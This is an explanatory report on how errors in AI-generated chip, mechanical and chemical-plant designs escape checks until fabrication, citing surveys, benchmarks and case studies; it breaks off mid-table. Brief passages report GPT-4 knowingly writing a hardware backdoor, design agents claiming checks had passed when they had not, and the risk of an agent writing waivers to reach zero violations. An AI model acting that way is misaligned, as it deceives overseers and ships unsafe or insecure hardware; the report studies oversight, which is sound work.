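# Overseeing AI-generated physical designs when errors surface only after fabrication

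## Why can errors in a physical design stay hidden until it is built?

A physical design is a set of instructions for making an object, such as the layout of a chip, the drawing of a bracket or the flow diagram of a chemical plant. Engineers check these instructions before anyone acts on them, using rule-checking software, simulation, mathematical proof, small-scale trials and the judgement of colleagues. Some errors still get through and turn up in the finished object, where correcting them can take months and cost millions of dollars.

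AI systems now do part of the designing. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes tools that search through possible chip architectures for ones that are faster, smaller or use less power. (EDA, electronic design automation, is the software engineers use to design chips.) *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (Xu, Li and Schlichtmann, 2026) reviews language models that write both a circuit's code and the tests for it.

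The generator is the person or AI system that produces a design. A checker is any test, tool or reviewer that accepts or rejects the design before construction. Ground truth is how the built object behaves in its intended use. A false pass occurs when a checker accepts a faulty design. *Prompt. Verify. Repeat. LLMs in the Hardware Verification Cycle*, by Hassan, Nadeem and colleagues, gives an example from chip design. Engineers write an expected behaviour as an "assertion", and software tests the circuit against it. If the assertion is wrong, a circuit with a bug can satisfy it.

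The specification states in writing what the design must do and the limits it must respect. Verification checks whether a design or model meets its specification, while validation checks whether it matches reality and the actual need. An object can therefore pass every verification test and still not meet that need. NASA's systems engineering guidance ties verification to each "shall" statement in the requirements and validation to the intended purpose in the intended environment.

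### A chip

Engineers spend most of their hours on a chip project writing and checking code. This code, called register-transfer level (RTL) code, describes how data moves between the chip's small internal memories at each tick of its clock. Engineers check it in two main ways. A testbench feeds inputs to a simulated circuit and compares its outputs with the expected ones. Formal verification proves mathematically that the circuit satisfies stated properties for every input and state the proof covers. According to Wong and colleagues, checking takes up to 70% of the effort on some projects, and one full run of the tests for a complex chip can use thousands of processor core-hours. Engineers can fix an error found at this stage by editing the code and rerunning the checks.

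Simulation is slow, though. Engineers can speed it up by loading the design onto racks of programmable chips, called emulators, which run at about 50 MHz, roughly a thousand times faster than simulation in software. Even so, one second of operation on a 3 GHz chip takes a minute to emulate and almost seventeen hours to simulate in software, so nobody simulates a year of use.

Once the tests meet their targets, the team freezes the RTL code. Software then translates it into logic gates, places them and routes the wires between them. The final checks cover timing, power supply and whether the layout matches the circuit. They also include the design rule check (DRC), which automatically tests the layout against the manufacturer's geometric rules. The manual for these rules can exceed a thousand pages. Fixing a logic bug at this stage already takes more work than it did a few months earlier,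 because every change after the freeze needs formal approval and new verification.

The next step is tape-out, the release of the finished layout for manufacture. The factory turns the layout into a set of masks, which work like stencils for the chip's layers. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* puts the cost of a set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for the old 90 to 45 nanometre generations, over $10 million at 7 nanometres and near $40 million at 3. A University of Cambridge teaching table gives a much higher figure for 45 nanometres, $3 million, and lists a single silicon wafer at $5,000. Making more copies of a chip with existing masks is therefore much cheaper than making a revised version, which needs new ones.

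The wait matters as much as the money. Wong and colleagues give 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to the first chips in one passage and 3 to 4 months for fabrication in another. A company can save several weeks by paying for priority. Sometimes the returned chip does not even start. The first version rarely goes into production, so most teams budget time for at least one respin, a further manufacturing round to correct the chip. A small respin changes only some of the wiring masks, while a large one sends the team back through coding, verification and layout, and usually requires a whole new mask set. For AI chips, where competitors release new products quickly, Wong and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs billions.

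### A machined or printed part

Errors in mechanical parts are easier to catch before fabrication, at least when the parts are small. An engineer draws the part as a three-dimensional computer-aided design (CAD) model, and software can check within minutes whether it fits the adjacent parts and whether a cutting tool can reach every surface. Finite-element simulation then divides the part into many small pieces and calculates stress, heat or fields across them. A run takes minutes to days, depending on its complexity.

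How far a simulation's results can be trusted depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely it represents the physics and conditions of the real object. NASA's handbook on models and simulations (2026) uses the term "domain of validation" for the range of inputs over which a model's results agree well with a trusted comparison, such as measurements on the real system. Outside that range, the software still produces numbers that look just as precise.

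After simulation, a workshop can print a plastic prototype overnight or machine a metal one in days or weeks. The engineer measures it, checks its fit, loads it until it breaks, and changes the model. For a simple bracket, this process is cheap and may be quicker than debating the simulation. The expensive commitment comes later, with production tooling. A steel mould for a plastic part commonly takes weeks to make and costs thousands of dollars or far more. Testing a printed prototype can still leave errors undetected, because the moulded part will not have quite the same strength, even with the same shape.

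The cost of fixing an error rises much faster when the part belongs to a large machine. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) estimates the cost of fixing an error in the requirements of a project resembling a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite. It sets the cost at 1 unit if the team finds the error while still writing the requirements.

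| Phase in which the team finds the error | Relative cost of the fix |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 |
| Design | 3–8 |
| Manufacture | 7–16 |
| Integration and test | 21–78 |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 |

The last range is too wide to plan with, but the trend is clear enough. There is a big jump in cost between manufacture and integration, and a faulty part is most expensive once other things depend on it.

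### A chemical process

A chemical plant is usually built only once, so the first full-size version is also the product. The design starts in a laboratory and becomes a flow diagram, which shows the plant's units and what passes between them. Engineers then write heat and materials balances, equations that account for the energy and matter entering and leaving each unit, and use them to size the equipment. They can check all of this on paper, and changing it takes little more than their time.

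*Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a RAND Corporation study, uses data on 44 North American plants, most of them the first of their kind. Research took 25 months on average, project definition 14, engineering design 20, construction 24 and start-up 7. The stages overlap because construction usually begins before the design is half finished. The data are over forty years old and simulation software has improved since, but the order of events has not changed much.

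Between the laboratory and the full plant, a company may build a pilot plant, a small working version of the process. *Understand Pilot-Plant Design Specifications*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, recommends a flexible unit that operators can quickly modify to try other arrangements. A pilot plant is still expensive, and Merrow and colleagues found that companies asked for one only when they could not get the design information any other way. Some firms were willing to go straight from the bench to commercial scale.

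The engineer Richard Palluzi, interviewed in AIChE's *What Engineers Can Expect from the Pilot Plant Design, Construction and Operation* (2025), recalls a process for extracting a valuable element from a plant's feed. All the laboratory work indicated that the process was feasible and would be profitable. The pilot plant was too unreliable and needed a major redesign. The redesigned version worked but cost too much to be profitable, and the company dropped the project before investing in a full plant. This is a single anecdote from someone promoting a course on pilot plants, but it shows an error that the laboratory work had not revealed.

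Construction rarely exposes a design error. According to Merrow and colleagues, problems that engineers miss on paper usually appear at start-up. The crew runs the equipment first with air or water, then at working temperature and pressure, and finally with the real materials. By start-up, the company has paid for the entire plant. Of the 43 plants with production data, 22 failed to reach 85% of their design capacity, the usual minimum target, in the second six months after start-up. Nearly a quarter produced half their capacity or less, and many of those never recovered and had their capacity ratings permanently lowered by their owners. At half capacity, the capital cost of each tonne of product nearly doubles.

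Design errors are only one cause of trouble in early operation, and *Closing the Operational Performance Gap*, by the consultancy IPA, attributes more of that trouble to business-led decisions than to technical or design shortfalls. That may well be right for projects in general. RAND's sample leaned heavily towards new technology, and RAND left out production lost to weak demand or a shortage of feedstock.

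### Four reasons why errors stay hidden

There are at least four reasons an error can go unnoticed until a design is built, and whether more checking by designers would help depends on the reason.

An error can stay hidden because the specification itself is wrong. Suppose that a bracket must hold a pump, and the specification gives the pump's weight but leaves out its vibration. The simulation applies the stated weight, the reviewer compares the result with the stated limit, and the design passes, but the bracket cracks after a month in service. More checks against the same specification would also have missed the problem. Xu and colleagues warn that in chip design even minor specification errors spread through later stages and reappear as low-level symptoms that are hard to trace to their origin. An AI system that writes both the circuit and its tests from one faulty specification can make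 this worse, because the tests will contain the same error as the circuit and will not reveal it.

*The checker omits some physics.* Merrow and colleagues record this remark from the process industries: "We should have known we couldn't hold a liquid phase in that reactor." A materials balance that assumes the contents are liquid can add up even when the real contents boil. In this case the specification may be correct, and repeating the same calculation won't reveal the error. The engineer needs a calculation that includes boiling, or an experiment.

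*Nobody tests the faulty case.* A chip may work correctly except when a buffer is full while an interrupt (a signal demanding the processor's attention) is waiting. The simulator represents both events correctly and would expose the bug if a test combined them. But a circuit that takes just two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 10²² years. Engineers therefore choose cases by judgement and constrained random sampling, and use formal proof on the blocks where it is practical. More testing helps with this kind of error, but with diminishing returns.

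An error can stay hidden when manufacture or use differs from what the designer assumed. Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip is a recent example from manufacture. TechRadar's *100% Nvidia's fault* quotes the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang: "It was functional, but the design flaw caused the yield to be low." Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work. After news that the flaw could delay the chips by months, Nvidia raised the yield by changing a mask, heise online's *Blackwell* reports. A logic simulation can't reveal such a problem, because the logic is correct. To guard against differences in use, NASA tells its engineers not to rely on a reused part's record in its original application. They must verify and validate the part again for the new system, because the old tests covered different conditions.

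These categories overlap somewhat. One could call the missing vibration a wrong assumption about use, or say that the reactor's designers failed to test the boiling case. The distinction is still useful because each category needs a different remedy, and a company can spend a great deal on the remedy for one when the error belongs to another.

### Where software is different, and where it isn't

Programmers can usually run a program minutes after writing it, on the same kind of machine that customers will use, so they can easily check whether much ordinary software works. They can also send out a correction after release. Hassan and colleagues note that an error found in a chip after tape-out, however, typically requires new silicon because a software update cannot repair it.

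Some hardware errors can be fixed or worked around after manufacture. Engineers work around many chip bugs by changing the firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. They can also disable a defective core and sell the chip at a discount. A mistake in the logic of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is closer to a software bug, because the owner can rewrite that chip's logic after manufacture. Some software, meanwhile, is hard to test in real conditions. For example, engineers cannot take a spacecraft on a practice flight to test its control code. Software and hardware therefore differ mostly in how soon, and at what cost, the designer can see a design working in real conditions.

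This is related to what AI researchers call scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI on work that people cannot easily judge unaided because it is too long, too difficult or too expensive to check directly.

An AI-generated design whose faults show only after fabrication fits that description, even if the supervisor is an expert with excellent tools. Engineers faced the same difficulty with human designers long before AI, and they have developed many partial solutions. How far can they trust those solutions when an AI produces the design? And what can we learn from engineering practice about supervising AI wherever checking its work is slow or expensive?

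## How often do checked designs fail, and how have AI-made designs fared?

Most chip designs that pass their checks still need at least one respin. The main figures come from *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey by the Wilson Research Group and Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software. Only 5% of respondents on IC/ASIC projects (ordinary chips, as opposed to rewritable FPGAs) reported first-silicon success, meaning the chip needed no respin before production. In 2024 the figure was 14.4%.

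### The base rate

Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a companion summary, reports that the survey had 604 participants, 320 on IC/ASIC projects and 284 on FPGA projects. If all 320 answered the question about respins, 5% is 16 people, and sampling error alone would put the true figure between about 3% and 8%. The drop from 14.4% is therefore probably too large to be chance, if the 2024 sample was of a similar size.

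First-time success used to be more common. For about twenty years, roughly 30% of projects achieved it, and Siemens EDA's 2022 figure of 24% was the lowest up to then. FPGA teams can reload a faulty design, so the survey measures their bugs that reached production instead. Siemens EDA's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* reports that 87% of FPGA projects in 2024 had at least one non-trivial bug reach production, and 60% had two or more. Such bugs have since become more common.

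Errors in a chip's logic remain a major cause of respins. Survey respondents also blamed firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing, though Siemens EDA's summaries give no percentages for these. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) suggests that more problems now come from interactions between parts. A product can fail under real operating conditions even if each block passed its tests and proofs and the software started up on an emulator. Different teams may have checked the parts separately, and may not have written down some of the assumptions connecting them.

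The survey shows that the usual checks, even combined, rarely get a chip into production on the first attempt. It does not show that 95% of first chips fail to function, because a company may respin a working chip to raise its yield or cut its power consumption.

The 5% warrants caution for several reasons. Siemens sells verification tools, so it benefits when verification looks hard. The survey changed how it recruits participants in 2024, so the 2024 and 2026 results are comparable with each other but less so with earlier ones. Many respondents, and a growing share, work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. If 20% of simpler chips and 3% of accelerators succeeded first time, a sample with one-third accelerators would show 14% success and a sample with nine-tenths would show 5%, even if neither kind had become harder to get right. Such a big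 shift in two years seems unlikely, so the mix of respondents probably explains only part of the fall.

We can't tell from the survey whether AI caused any of this. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants report using AI in verification beyond trials and pilot projects, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated across their work. The survey counts older machine-learning and optimisation methods as AI, so the 82.8% figure doesn't measure how many use language models. Participants use AI mostly to find the causes of bugs, write tests and analyse how much of the design the tests have covered. They name faster debugging and higher productivity as the main benefits, and connecting AI to existing tools, data quality and trust as the main obstacles.

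Siemens EDA's summaries do not compare respins between teams that use AI and teams that don't, and the comparison would be weak anyway. If 17.2% of the IC/ASIC respondents don't use AI, that is about 55 people, and at a 5% success rate fewer than three of them would have had a chip work the first time. First-time success also began to decline before language models wrote much hardware code, since it had already reached a record low in 2022.

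### Chip-Chat

The record of AI-written chips that reached manufacture starts in 2023. In *Chip-Chat*, Blocklove, Garg and colleagues (2023) paired an experienced engineer with GPT-4 to design a small 8-bit processor. It had to fit into 1,000 standard cells, the ready-made pieces engineers assemble into logic. GPT-4 wrote all of the processor's code and most of its specification. The engineer guided GPT-4 part by part and wrote the tests and a wrapper connecting the processor to the shared chip that would carry it. The conversation took 125 messages, and the engineer asked GPT-4 to redo unsatisfactory answers 65 times.

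GPT-4 was much worse at checking than at designing. It repeatedly failed to write plausible testbenches, and many did not compile. The engineer therefore tested all 24 of the processor's instructions with hand-written programs, both in simulation and on an FPGA. This may have helped, because hand-written tests were less likely to repeat GPT-4's mistakes.

The team sent this processor for manufacture. Hammond Pearce, one of its members, then used GPT-4 to design a larger one called QTcore-C1. Pearce reports in *QTCore-C1* that the work was divided as before, with GPT-4 writing the working code and Pearce writing the tests. Pearce also gave the chip a memory-protection scheme, mainly to see whether GPT-4 would knowingly write a backdoor around it, and GPT-4 did.

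In June 2023, QTcore-C1 won a contest whose prize was fabrication, according to NYU Tandon's *From "Chip Chat" to "Chip In Hand"*. The finished chip ran a Christmas light show, according to NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT designed a processor, and it has been successfully fabricated*. The light show proves that the chip can run a program, but it uses only some of the chip's functions.

### Jalapeño

AI has also contributed to chips that companies use in large numbers. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes an AI system that has arranged blocks in the layouts of several generations of TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

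OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for running language models in data centres, is a newer example with more measurements. When OpenAI (2026) announced it in June, the company said that its own models had accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process" but did not list those parts. *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), reports some specifics from OpenAI. AI assistance reduced the area of the matrix engine, which multiplies grids of numbers, by 10%, and that of the SIMD units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, by 8%. These blocks also had better timing and power than the initial versions, though OpenAI did not specify the conditions, such as voltage and temperature, for that comparison.

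The AI was therefore improving blocks that already existed in some form. OpenAI's engineers designed the architecture, Broadcom handled the silicon implementation, and Celestica worked on the boards and racks.

OpenAI says the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, which it believes is a record for a high-performance chip. Shan and colleagues count about sixteen months from the first hiring to tape-out in November 2025. Both figures could be right if OpenAI counts from about February 2025, but Shan and colleagues also say design work began in mid-2024. A summary line in OpenAI's announcement describes the nine months as "from design to production", although volume production will only build up during 2027. Neither figure isolates the AI's contribution, and OpenAI gives part of the credit to Broadcom's expertise and to close cooperation between its hardware and software teams.

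The first version of the Jalapeño chip, called A0, works. OpenAI says its samples run at the intended frequency and power. Shan and colleagues watched benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory, where the chip produced over 700 tokens (pieces of words) per second for a single user of the DeepSeek R1 model. They also confirmed that models answered a standard set of mathematics questions about as well on Jalapeño as on Nvidia's chips. The accuracy test matters because a chip with faulty arithmetic could be fast and still give bad answers.

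However, OpenAI supplied all the performance figures, and the tests used single requests, which strain a system less than the long exchanges that occur in real use. OpenAI planned to keep gathering reliability data with its data-centre partners through January.

By August a revised version, B0, was in the factory, with about 25% better performance per watt. If B0 goes into production, Jalapeño will not count as a first-silicon success under the survey's definition, even though A0 worked. Many of the respins in the survey may also have followed a first version that worked.

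### Redwood

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, gave AI a much larger share of the work. According to *Redwood* (2026), two human architects wrote a high-level specification for a low-power AI accelerator for machines such as robots. The company's AI system then wrote the RTL code, the tests, the formal proofs, the firmware and the software that runs on the accelerator. The work took less than two weeks, and nobody intervened after the specification stage.

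Architect Labs reports coverage of 95% for each block. Coverage measures how much of a design, or of a list of situations, the tests have exercised. Tests with high coverage can still check for the wrong results, and a rare bug may be in the remaining 5%. The AI wrote both the design and its tests, so the two could share a misreading of the specification. The best evidence against a serious misreading is that the accelerator runs language models on real hardware.

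That hardware is an FPGA, though. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*, reports that Redwood currently exists only as a design on an AMD chip running at 250 MHz. Architect Labs says Redwood would have 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano while using about 47% less power. It estimated these figures from FPGA measurements, assuming Samsung made the chip on an 8-nanometre process. Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection".

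An FPGA test can show that Redwood's logic works, at least at the speed tested, but it can't reveal faults in layout, masks or manufacture because Redwood hasn't reached those stages yet. Architect Labs reports that it can verify a change to the specification and load the new design onto the FPGA in under 48 hours, whereas a respin of a manufactured chip would take months.

The extent of the company's testing of the accelerator is also unclear. According to the paper's abstract, the FPGA version runs Llama and Qwen models with several billion parameters. *EdgeALM* (2026), which presents a competing accelerator, describes Redwood's evaluation as limited to text from a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Both could be true if Architect Labs ran the larger models but published results only for the small one.

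### A project that logged its failures

*AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a record of what went wrong, which the more famous cases lack. Over about six months, Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of an accelerator for encryption and digital signatures that should resist quantum computers. A developer set the tasks and reviewed everything the AI produced before it reached the tools or the hardware. The finished design runs on an FPGA.

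Park and colleagues logged 232 tasks and scored 71.6% as successes. The rate was 85% for documentation, 53% for synthesis and optimisation (turning the code into an efficient circuit), and 50% for getting the design to work on the real board. A task counted as a success if it eventually met its goal, even after human corrections. Among tasks with records of whether corrections were needed, about half needed at least one. The team thinks the AI did worse on hardware because the information it needed was often in the physical device and not in any file it could read. That sounds plausible, but this was one project, scored by its own team, and the 50% rate is based on only 14 tasks.

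One bug in this project got through a series of checks. To sign a message, the circuit generates a candidate signature and rejects it if any of its numbers is too large. The memory delivered the numbers with a short delay, so the circuit decided before the last one or two arrived. The circuit still passed all its known-answer tests, which compare outputs with the correct answers for a fixed set of inputs, because none of those inputs produced a candidate whose only oversized number was at the very end.

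A further run of about 84,000 checks also found no errors and led to a premature claim of zero failures. Later random testing found a message for which the circuit accepted a bad candidate on the fifth try. After the repair, the accelerator signed 301,343 varied messages without an error. The team made the repair by loading a new design onto the FPGA, but in an ordinary chip the same bug would probably have required a respin.

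### Designs awaiting results

Several other AI-made designs have passed checks but have no published measurements from a manufactured chip. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes eleven designs from a student competition in which a language model wrote and revised the RTL code. Mentors and professional engineers finalised nine of them. All eleven passed the final layout checks and went to fabrication, but the paper stresses that the result is "not that an LLM autonomously designed a correct chip". Results from simulators and other tools determined whether each revision was acceptable.

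In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Yoshioka (2026) had AI agents design an analogue-to-digital converter, a circuit that turns voltages into numbers. The layout passed its checks and met the specification in a simulation that included the electrical effects of the wiring. When the agents had an earlier design to work from, they needed no human help. But they sometimes reported that a check had passed when it hadn't, and Yoshioka concluded that someone or something other than the design agent must verify the design.

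In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one person directing AI agents took a small design to tape-out in five weeks, with machine-checked proofs. Kundu reports in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that VerCore, a processor designed by an AI agent, has gone from specification to layout file. Circuit boards are quicker to make than chips, and VentureBeat's *Quilter's AI just designed an 843-part Linux computer* reports that an AI-designed board started up on the first try. Quilter, whose AI designed the board, estimates that only about 10% of first versions do.

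The table sets out the designs with the most detailed records.

| Design | What the AI did | What people did | Checks passed | Manufactured? | Results on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QTcore-C1 | Wrote all code except the wrapper | Guided the AI, wrote the tests and wrapper | Simulation with human-written tests | Yes | Ran a light show |
| Jalapeño | Sped up parts of the design, shrank some blocks | Designed the architecture, handled implementation | OpenAI's announcement lists none | Yes, as samples | Target frequency and power; speed and accuracy on several language models |
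| Redwood | Everything below the specification | Wrote the specification | 95% coverage of each block, formal proofs | No, runs on an FPGA | Runs language models at 250 MHz |
| Park and colleagues' accelerator | Wrote most code, tests and software | Set tasks, reviewed everything, made corrections | Known-answer tests (which missed a bug), then random tests | No, runs on an FPGA | 301,343 signatures without error after the repair |
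| Eleven student designs | Wrote and revised code | Directed the AI, finalised the designs | Final layout checks | Submitted | None yet |
| Yoshioka's converter | Wrote circuit and layout, ran the tools | Wrote the specification, supplied a reference design in some runs | Layout checks, simulation of the layout | No report of it | None yet |

### Why these cases don't add up to a success rate

Nobody appears to have published a respin rate for AI-made chips. Park and colleagues found no earlier study of how an AI assistant's reliability varies across the phases of a real hardware project.

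We can't estimate how often AI-made designs work from announced successes, mainly because we don't know how many attempts they came from. Suppose 100 teams each send an AI-made chip for manufacture and five work the first time. Those five teams issue press releases, and the other 95 keep quiet or wait for their second version. If only ten teams had tried and half had succeeded, the public would see the same five press releases.

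The cases are also too different to count together. "AI-designed" can mean that a model shrank one block by 10% or that it wrote everything below the specification. QTcore-C1 was a small processor on an old 130-nanometre process, and a competent engineer's version might well have worked first time too. Comparing it with the survey's 5% would make little sense, because that figure comes largely from people working on far more complex chips.

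Even a fair count would measure the AI together with the people and tools around it. Park and colleagues' developer corrected about half of the AI's recorded work before the team accepted it, and nobody knows how the accelerator would have turned out without those corrections. The combined rate would be useful to a company that plans to keep such a developer, but a poor guide for one that wants to cut back on review because the AI's chips have worked so far.

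The eleven student designs could provide a small but fair sample, because the organisers named them before anyone knew whether the chips would work. If the organisers report every result, including the failures, the number of attempts will be known. But eleven is so few that even if all the chips work, the true success rate for such designs could be as low as about 76%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

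## What do design rule checks catch, and what do they miss?

The eleven student designs all passed their final layout checks, so a factory can probably make them. But passing is only weak evidence that the chips will work, because the best known of those checks, the design rule check (DRC), covers only shapes.

### How a DRC works

A chip layout is a stack of flat drawings, one for each layer. A wire is a long thin rectangle in a metal layer, and a via, which joins wires in neighbouring layers, is a small square between them. The manufacturer supplies a rule file that lists the limits for every layer in a form that software can run. The DRC software measures the shapes against those limits and reports the position of each shape that breaks a rule.

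The most basic rules concern width, spacing and enclosure. A wire that is too narrow may come out with a break in it, and two wires that are too close may merge. Enclosure is the distance a wire must extend beyond the edges of a via, and it matters because the factory can't line up the layers perfectly. Suppose one layer can land up to 30 nanometres to the side of the next. A wire that extends 40 nanometres past the via on every side will still cover it, but if the wire extends only 20 nanometres, part of the via could miss it.

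Many rules are more specific. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that requires a certain via to be exactly as wide as the wire it touches. The rule comes from ASAP7, a 7-nanometre process kit for research. In the same paper, one full check took between 10 seconds and 3 hours for designs of up to about 95,000 standard cells.

Engineers sometimes want to keep a shape that breaks a rule. The usual example is a memory cell, which manufacturers pack more tightly than the general rules allow because they have tested that exact cell many times. The engineer then requests a waiver, a record that accepts one violation in one place, normally with the manufacturer's agreement. The DRC software omits waived violations from later reports, so engineers don't have to search for new errors among thousands of old ones. But a waiver that covers an area rather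 than one exact shape can hide a new error in that area. An AI agent with permission to write waivers could also reach zero violations without repairing anything, so that permission is better left with people.

### The companion checks

A layout can obey every geometric rule and still implement the wrong circuit, so engineers also run a layout-versus-schematic (LVS) comparison. The software identifies the transistors and their connections from the shapes in the layout, then compares them with the schematic, the diagram of the intended circuit.

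*AnalogLayoutWorld* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) describes an error of this kind in a comparator, a circuit that detects which of two voltages is higher. Two of its transistors should each have taken their control signal from the opposite side of the circuit, but an agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash connected each one to its own side. The layout was compact, passed the design rule check (DRC), and had the right names on all twelve external connections, but the layout-versus-schematic (LVS) check found the error.

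LVS can also be too lenient. Designers often split a wide transistor into parallel strips called fingers. Two 2-micrometre fingers have the same total width as four 1-micrometre fingers, so a check that compares only total width would accept either, although the two versions can behave differently in a sensitive analogue circuit. *The Code Behind the Layout* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a check that compares the devices finger by finger.

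Electrical rule checks look for connections that are almost always mistakes, such as a transistor with an unconnected control input or a low-voltage transistor on a high-voltage supply. LVS won't report these if the schematic contains the same mistake.

The remaining checks cover timing and power. Before layout, engineers can only estimate how long the wires will be. Afterwards, software calculates the resistance and capacitance of each real wire, adds up the delays along every path through the logic, and compares the total with the time available. The time left over is the slack, and a negative slack means a signal arrives too late. *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) reports that a small communications circuit with a clock period of 3.4 nanoseconds had a worst slack of +1.59 nanoseconds before routing and −0.445 afterwards. Optimisation brought it back to −0.09, which is still too late,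 even though the same layout had no DRC violations.

Power analysis covers the voltage lost along the supply wires and the current through each wire and via. Too much current gradually moves the metal atoms until the connection fails, possibly years after the chip passed all its tests.

### Circuit boards and mechanical parts

Circuit boards have close equivalents of these checks, with larger dimensions. Board software tests the width of the copper tracks, the gaps between them and the ring of copper around each drilled hole. It also compares the tracks with the schematic and flags two outputs that drive the same wire. A common error that these checks miss is a wrong footprint. The footprint is the library drawing of the pads a component attaches to. If someone has drawn it as a mirror image, the board will match its schematic and obey its rules, but the component won't fit when it arrives.

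The rules for a mechanical part depend on how the workshop will make it. A moulded part needs slightly tapered sides so it can slide out of the mould, and walls of fairly even thickness so it cools without sinking or warping. A machined part can't have a sharp vertical corner inside a pocket, because the cutting tool is round. A printed part needs support under steep overhangs and walls thick enough for the printer to form. CAD software can test for all of these.

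Manufacturing rules for mechanical parts are less strict than a chip factory's. A mould maker may well accept an awkward shape for more money, while a chip factory will usually refuse a layout with violations it hasn't waived. A bracket also has no schematic, so it has no exact equivalent of a layout-versus-schematic (LVS) check. The closest is an interference check, which finds parts of an assembly that would occupy the same space. A bracket can pass that check and meet every manufacturing rule but still be too weak for its load.

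### Four faults in one small layout

For example, a small circuit called a selector might control a heater. Input A carries the ordinary heater command, and input B is fixed at 0, which means "off". A third input, S, comes from an alarm. According to the specification, the output must follow A when S is 0 and B when S is 1.

If two wires run 120 nanometres apart where the rule file requires 140, the design rule check (DRC) reports the exact spot. A layout-versus-schematic (LVS) check would pass this layout, because the wires are still separate in the drawing.

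If the connections of A and B are swapped but both wires have legal widths and gaps, the DRC finds nothing. LVS reports the swap, because the schematic connects A to the transistors that conduct when S is 0, while the layout connects B to them.

If the schematic has A and B swapped and the layout matches it, DRC and LVS both pass. An engineer needs a functional test to find this error. With A at 1, B at 0 and S at 0, the simulated output is 0, but the specification requires 1.

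The specification can also be wrong. For example, its author might assume that the alarm sends 1 in an emergency and 0 the rest of the time, when the alarm in the real product does the opposite. The installed chip would then keep the heater off in normal use and let it run in an emergency. The schematic, the layout and the test all match the specification, so no automatic check against it can reveal the problem. A simulation of the whole heater might, but only if somebody had modeled the alarm correctly, and that person could have corrected the specification directly.

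### What makes rules useful, and where they run out

A design rule reduces a question about manufacturing to a measurement. If a gap is 120 nanometres wide and the minimum is 140, the layout fails the check, and anyone who reruns the software will get the same result. This is valuable when an AI system generated the layout, because a persuasive explanation of the design makes no difference to the result. Even a check that takes three hours is much faster than manufacturing the chip and discovering the same fault months later.

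Design rule checks measure widths and gaps as a proxy for whether a shape will print correctly. Manufacturers set the limits largely by making test patterns and seeing which ones fail. At small dimensions, how well a shape prints depends on the shapes around it, so an unusual arrangement can print badly even though every width and gap is within the limits. Engineers call such a place a hotspot. Manufacturers add rules for known hotspots, keep libraries of bad patterns and simulate the printing, but they can write rules only for problems that someone has predicted or seen.

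Human designers reuse familiar arrangements that factories have long experience making. An automated search may combine legal shapes in ways nobody has tried. It is reasonable to worry that AI-made layouts therefore contain more hotspots, but this has not yet been shown. Showing it would take careful printing simulations or manufactured chips.

A set of checks can also omit a known danger. One task in *AnalogLayoutWorld* was to lay out a voltage regulator that had to deliver 30 milliamps. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's layout passed DRC, LVS and every required simulation, but sent the whole current through ten vias between two metal layers. The process's published limit is 0.48 milliamps per via at 90 °C, so ten vias can carry 4.8 milliamps and the circuit needed at least 63. GPT-6 Astra used 462. The faulty layout lost some marks for quality but still scored 0.84 out of 1, against 0.96 for GPT-6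 Astra's. The via limit was well known and easy to check, but meeting it wasn't a condition for passing.

### How AI agents do under independent checks

Several recent benchmarks let AI agents use chip-design tools and then judge the layouts with separate checks. The separate checks matter because agents sometimes report a pass that never happened, as Yoshioka found with the analogue-to-digital converter. Even an accurate report may cover too little. *Evaluating AI Agents for Industrial-Level Chip Floorplanning* (2026), a study of how agents arrange a chip's large blocks, distinguishes between a script that runs, a layout with valid geometry and a good layout.

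The broadest of these tests starts from a written specification and ends with a finished layout. In *IC-Atlas*, Wong (2026) gave six agents 24 digital and 9 analogue tasks. Independent evaluators applied functional tests and physical checks to the results, analysed the timing and power of the digital circuits, and simulated the analogue circuits with the electrical effects of their wiring. Over 396 runs, 25.0% of the digital and 35.2% of the analogue final submissions qualified. These figures are consistent with two runs per agent on each task, which would mean 72 successes in 288 digital runs and 38 in 108 analogue runs. The two sets of tasks were not matched for difficulty, so the higher analogue rate doesn't show that analogue design is easier for AI.

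Successful runs in IC-Atlas often greatly improved their designs. Unsuccessful agents had trouble anticipating how a choice at one stage would affect another, and didn't always repair faults that a check had already diagnosed. Some also lost valid designs or earlier improvements as they kept optimising.

Agents in *AnalogLayoutWorld* have the narrower job of drawing the layout for a finished circuit. Each of 13 combinations of model and agent software had three attempts at each of 40 circuits, with three hours per attempt. They produced a layout file in 91.1% of attempts but met all the acceptance criteria in only 21.3%. That 21.3% is an average across systems whose results varied widely.

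| System | Passed DRC | Passed LVS | Passed all simulations | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
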